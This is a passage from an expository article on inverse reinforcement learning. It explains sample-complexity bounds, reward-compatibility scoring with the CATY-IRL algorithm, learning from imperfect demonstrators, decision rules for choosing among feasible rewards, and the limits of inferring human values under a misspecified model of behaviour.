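All of these bounds grow with the number of states. A driver's state includes position, speed and the positions of other cars, so the number of states is enormous or infinite. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle that many states when they share a simple structure. In a linear Markov decision process, for example, the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, and the amount of data needed depends on d rather than on the number of states.

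Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that even with this structure, the number of expert observations needed to learn the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, S. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask for its action in any state.

Another of their results shows that a few states can matter a lot, because observing one more expert action can rule out the last nonzero reward. A reward built from the features makes the expert optimal only if no alternative ranks above the expert's action. If no such reward can separate the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives at any step, the only feasible reward is zero everywhere.

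If the learner already knows the expert's policy, the number of exploration episodes needed no longer depends on S, and order (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors. But a learner who has only demonstrations does not know the policy. The set also contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them.

### Scoring rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

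Lazzati and colleagues responded by replacing the yes-or-no test with a score, in a framework they call reward compatibility. A reward's score is the highest total that any policy can achieve under it, minus the expert's total. Feasible rewards score 0, and higher scores mean a worse fit.

In their example, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. Her true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so she always eats the muffin.

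| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin and cake swapped | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup far ahead | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly ahead, cake last | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three candidates. The score distinguishes the nearly correct reward in the first row from the reward in the second. However, the reward in the third row scores as well as the first even though it ranks soup above cake, because the expert's choice of the muffin doesn't show how she would rank the other two. P, Q and the zero reward all score 0.

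The score also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying the second row by 0.005 reduces its score to 0.01 without changing the preference for soup, so a low score means little unless the candidates are on a comparable scale. Lazzati and colleagues also define a multiplicative version of the score.

The score is easier to learn than the set because it requires only two totals for each reward. The learner can estimate the expert's total from the demonstrations, and rarely visited states have little effect on the result. In a linear problem, this estimate requires only the average features of the expert's behaviour.

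Estimating the best possible total requires exploration. The CATY-IRL algorithm (CompATibility for IRL) uses existing methods for reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores without knowing the reward, but well enough to find a good policy later for any reward. When a user then submits a candidate reward, CATY-IRL estimates both totals, scores the candidate by the difference between them, and compares the score with a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its scores are within ε of the true ones. In that case, a threshold of ε accepts every feasible reward and rejects every reward with a true score above 2ε.

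In a linear problem, the number of exploration episodes grows as (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) and the number of demonstrations as (H³d/ε²)log(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors. Neither depends on the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues did not test the algorithm in experiments, and they acknowledge that the linear assumption is too strong for many real problems. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extended the method to imperfect experts, for whom the number of exploration episodes grows at the same rate, and to fixed datasets when the number of states is small.

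### Is IRL harder than reinforcement learning?

The 2023 lower bound could not settle this question because its ε is the error in individual rewards, while error in reinforcement learning is the loss in total reward. The compatibility score is a difference between total rewards, so it allows a comparison with reinforcement learning.

For small, finite problems without a linear structure, Lazzati and colleagues proved that scoring all possible rewards takes a number of exploration episodes of order

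(H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ))

CATY-IRL matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The paper that introduced CATY-IRL also proves the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, improving the best earlier bound by a factor of H in its S term. If the user wants to score only a few rewards, the S inside the brackets disappears, and the rate is the same as for finding a good policy for one known reward.

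IRL therefore needs more exploration than reinforcement learning with a known reward if the learner has to be ready for every possible reward, and the gap grows with the number of states. With δ = 0.01 and equal constants, IRL needs about 3 times as many episodes for 10 states and about 200 times as many for 1,000. The extra exploration comes from not knowing which reward will matter. Reward-free exploration has the same sample complexity, even though it has no expert to interpret. CATY-IRL does not use the demonstrations while it explores, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows no faster than the number of episodes needed for a single known reward.

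## 2024 to 2026: narrowing the set, choosing within it, and learning human values

A machine that learns what people want by watching them ends up with a set of possible rewards, however much data it has, and it still has to act. Observing more demonstrators can shrink the set, and the machine can use a decision rule to choose an action based on the rewards that remain. But both help only if the set contains the person's true reward, and whether it does depends on the machine's model of human behaviour.

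### Learning from people who make mistakes

An optimal expert's behavior puts no upper limit on ζ, the loss from an action the expert avoids, but the learner can bound ζ by observing someone who takes that action and still does fairly well. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one, such as amateur racing drivers alongside professionals. They assume that the learner knows a bound ξ on how much less total reward each imperfect demonstrator gets than the optimal expert, starting from any state.

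In the door example, suppose a second person always presses green and so never goes inside. The learner knows that this person's total discounted loss is at most 1. The person loses ζ(outside, green) with each press, for a discounted total of 2ζ, so ζ can be at most 0.5. This excludes the reward that gives −100 for green outside, under which the second person would lose 200. The most informative demonstrators behave very differently from the expert but still lose little, while one who copied the expert would not exclude any more rewards.

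P and Q both stay in the set because both have ζ(outside, green) = 0.5. No other demonstrator in the same environment could separate them this way either, because the bounds restrict ζ but not V.

Whether a reward meets the bounds also depends on its scale. A penalty of 0.5 for green outside would lower the second person's total reward by exactly 1, so it stays in the set. An agent with that penalty makes the same choices in every environment as an agent with the penalty of 100. If all the bounds are above zero, every reward in the original set has a scaled-down copy in the smaller one. The bounds therefore limit how much reward is at stake, but they do not by themselves rule out any ranking of policies that the original set allowed.

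The smaller set can also take more data to estimate. If a demonstrator takes an action only 1% of the time, the limit on ζ is 100 times weaker than if they always took it, and the learner needs more observations to estimate how often they take it. Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the set requires at least as much data as with a single expert, and that rare actions can require much more.

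### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator comes with a declared shortfall, an upper limit on how far their total reward falls below the best possible. Each shortfall gives a linear constraint on the reward and its value function, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. If the declared shortfalls are correct, the true reward stays in the set. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

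The paper proves two guarantees for this method. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their shortfalls are small. The second allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, as long as they are varied enough that, under any badly wrong reward, at least one of them would fall further short than the declared limit allows.

The experiments tested this second case on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's average error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum entropy method's error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and only one demonstrator used each portal. In another test, each new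 demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, up to all 20. The error then fell to 0.002 for the first method and 0.330 for the maximum entropy method.

The error here is how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy, as measured by the learned reward. A reward that is the same everywhere has zero error and satisfies every constraint, but it is useless for choosing actions. Mixing it with any other reward reduces all the shortfalls. So if every declared shortfall is above zero, the set contains a flattened version of every possible reward, right or wrong. The paper requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, but nearly flat rewards meet that requirement too.

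To avoid flat rewards, the method uses a separate selection rule that picks, among the remaining rewards, one that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy that is probably much worse. Part of the improvement in the experiments therefore comes from this rule. Knowing that one demonstrator was better than another by at least some amount would exclude flat rewards directly, and the paper describes how to add such constraints.

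The language-model test is more demanding in this respect, because a flat reward would score 0.5. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. The researchers measured how often the learned scores ranked a correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. This win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than a flat reward, probably because most of the calls it learned from were wrong. The researchers did not train a model to act on the learned scores.

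The main weakness is that someone has to know the shortfalls. In the gridworld, the researchers set all of them to 0.1. When they are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. But this requires another way to tell good performance from bad, which a system that is learning someone's values may not have.

### Choosing when several rewards remain

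Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the task at hand. With the original wiring, red is the best choice under both P and Q, so the machine can act without knowing which is true. After the rewiring, green leads inside and red does nothing, and the best choice under P differs from the best choice under Q. The table shows the expected loss from different choices if P and Q are the only candidates and the machine starts outside.

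| The machine's choice | Loss if P is true | Loss if Q is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always press green | 0 | 2 |
| Always press red | 1 | 0 |
| Commit at the start to red with probability 2/3, otherwise to green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most IRL methods pick one feasible reward and treat it as true. This is simple, and it loses nothing if that reward is correct. But a machine that picks P when the person pursues Q loses 2, and the method gives no warning.

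Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that is the random commitment in the last row, and no other policy can guarantee an expected loss below 2/3. They call this remaining loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too large, the machine should get more data where possible.

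The additional data can include answers to questions as well as demonstrations. To tell P from Q, it would be enough to ask the person whether they would rather start inside or outside in the original environment. Someone who pursues P would say inside, and someone who pursues Q would say outside.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their approach with a simulated person, Alice, who values a ball, a square and a triangle differently. An algorithm called Rob-ReL estimates how much she prefers one way of driving along a road to another from six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons. The rewards that fit the feedback put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so the feedback does not show which way of driving she prefers. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by about 1.64. The true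 difference is 0.39.

The worst-case rule gives up some reward for its guarantee. In the door example, it loses 2/3 on average whichever reward is true. Its choice also depends on how large the rewards can be. If Q's rewards were 100 times larger, they would still fit the same behaviour, but the rule would choose red almost every time. With no limit on size, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy. Someone has to choose a limit, and even then the best policy is generally hard to compute.

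In their later paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging as a compromise. Minimising the average loss over a set of rewards is the same as maximising the average reward, so the machine only has to solve one planning problem. If P and Q have equal weight, their average favours red. But if P gave 3 for each step inside instead of 1, it would fit the expert equally well, and the average would favour green. The result depends on which rewards are averaged and how they are weighted.

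Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. In the original door environment, pressing red is the best action outside with probability 7/12 under a reward drawn this way, before anyone has observed the expert. Red is favoured because an agent that goes inside can use the better of two buttons from then on, whereas an agent that stays outside has to keep pressing green. Lazzati and Metelli correct for this by limiting values and advantages instead of rewards, so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

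For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in each state, the average of the feasible rewards is then, after rescaling, 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for every other action there. This follows from the explicit formula for the feasible set. The average includes positive and negative values of V equally, so the V terms cancel, and the average ζ is the same for every action the expert avoids.

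This reward, the centroid, is easy to learn from just a record of what the expert does in each state, without knowing the transition model. If the expert can reach 100 states and visits each in at least 10% of demonstrations, about 92 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 99% probability.

But the V terms were the only part of the formula that depended on where actions lead. In the rewired door environment, the centroid gives 1 for every press of red, so the machine stays outside and presses red forever. This is right if the person pursues Q, but not if they want to be inside. Lazzati and Metelli found similar behaviour in a gridworld where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. When they reversed the effects of the arrow actions, an agent using the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions, even though these now moved it the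 other way.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All these rules select from the set of rewards that fit a particular model of behaviour. If a person forgets things, puts off unpleasant tasks or misjudges risks, their true reward may not be in that set.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that must infer both a person's reward and how rational they are. The paper describes a person as a reward plus a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. Even if the machine knows the policy perfectly, every reward fits it under some planner. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

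Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to produce it, and once a program has the policy, it takes only a little more code to turn it into an absurd explanation. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that looks only at immediate reward. In any reasonable programming language, these explanations are close to the simplest possible. The second reward has the same form as the centroid when the expert visits every state.

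Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose the correct explanation is that a person wants to be inside and plans well. Another explanation is that they want to be outside and always choose the worst action for that goal. Its program needs only two extra minus signs. Watching the person after the rewiring would separate P from Q but not these two explanations, because someone who wants to be outside and always chooses the worst action would also press green.

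Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people would accept are much more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate explanation has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. The results about opposite rewards and absurd explanations do not depend on this conjecture.

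They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests, so they must already share such assumptions. The feasible reward set depends on a particularly strong one, that the expert acts optimally.

Skalse and Abate studied how much it matters if a more realistic model is still wrong in some details. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour can find the right optimal policies even when people behave differently, as long as in every state they take the best action more often than any worse one and take every action at least occasionally. Someone whose habits usually lead them to a worse action doesn't meet this condition. By Skalse and Abate's definition, the assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no error.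 This is partly because the definition requires a correct model to identify the reward well enough, and optimal behaviour often leaves too many possible rewards.

Small errors in the discount factor or the transition model can also make the inferred reward very wrong under all the standard models. For example, suppose an agent gets −49 for pressing red outside, 50 for each step inside and 0 for pressing green outside. With γ = 0.5 and the original wiring, going inside is worth 1 in total, so the agent should go in. With γ = 0.49, it is worth about −0.96, so the agent stays outside. A learner who sees this and believes γ is 0.5 will exclude the agent's true reward.

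The results on such errors describe the worst case, and examples like this one require large losses and gains that almost cancel out. But people do face choices like this, such as whether to study for years to enter a profession. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use IRL cautiously to infer preferences, check the learned rewards carefully and perhaps combine demonstrations with other data. Other data also require a model of behaviour. If someone says they would rather start inside, inferring what they want still requires an assumption about how their answers relate to their preferences.

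Declared shortfalls avoid part of this problem. They require only a limit on how much reward people lose through mistakes, not a model of why they make them. The same limit can cover forgetfulness, procrastination and bad habits. It can also help distinguish a reward from its opposite. If the person who always presses red wanted to avoid being inside, with the reward −P, they would lose 1 compared with staying outside. A declared shortfall of 0.1 rules out −P because this loss exceeds the limit.

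However, the same shortfall allows the reward −0.1·P, under which the person still wants to avoid being inside but cares much less about it. To exclude this reward, the learner has to know how much is at stake for the person as well as how well they do.

It is easiest to tell how far a demonstrator falls short when people already agree on what counts as success. Lap times show how far an amateur racing driver is behind a professional, and anyone who knows arithmetic can count the mistakes in someone's sums. There is no similar measure of how far someone's everyday choices fall short of their values. The machine's designers would already need to know a good deal about those values to estimate the gap.
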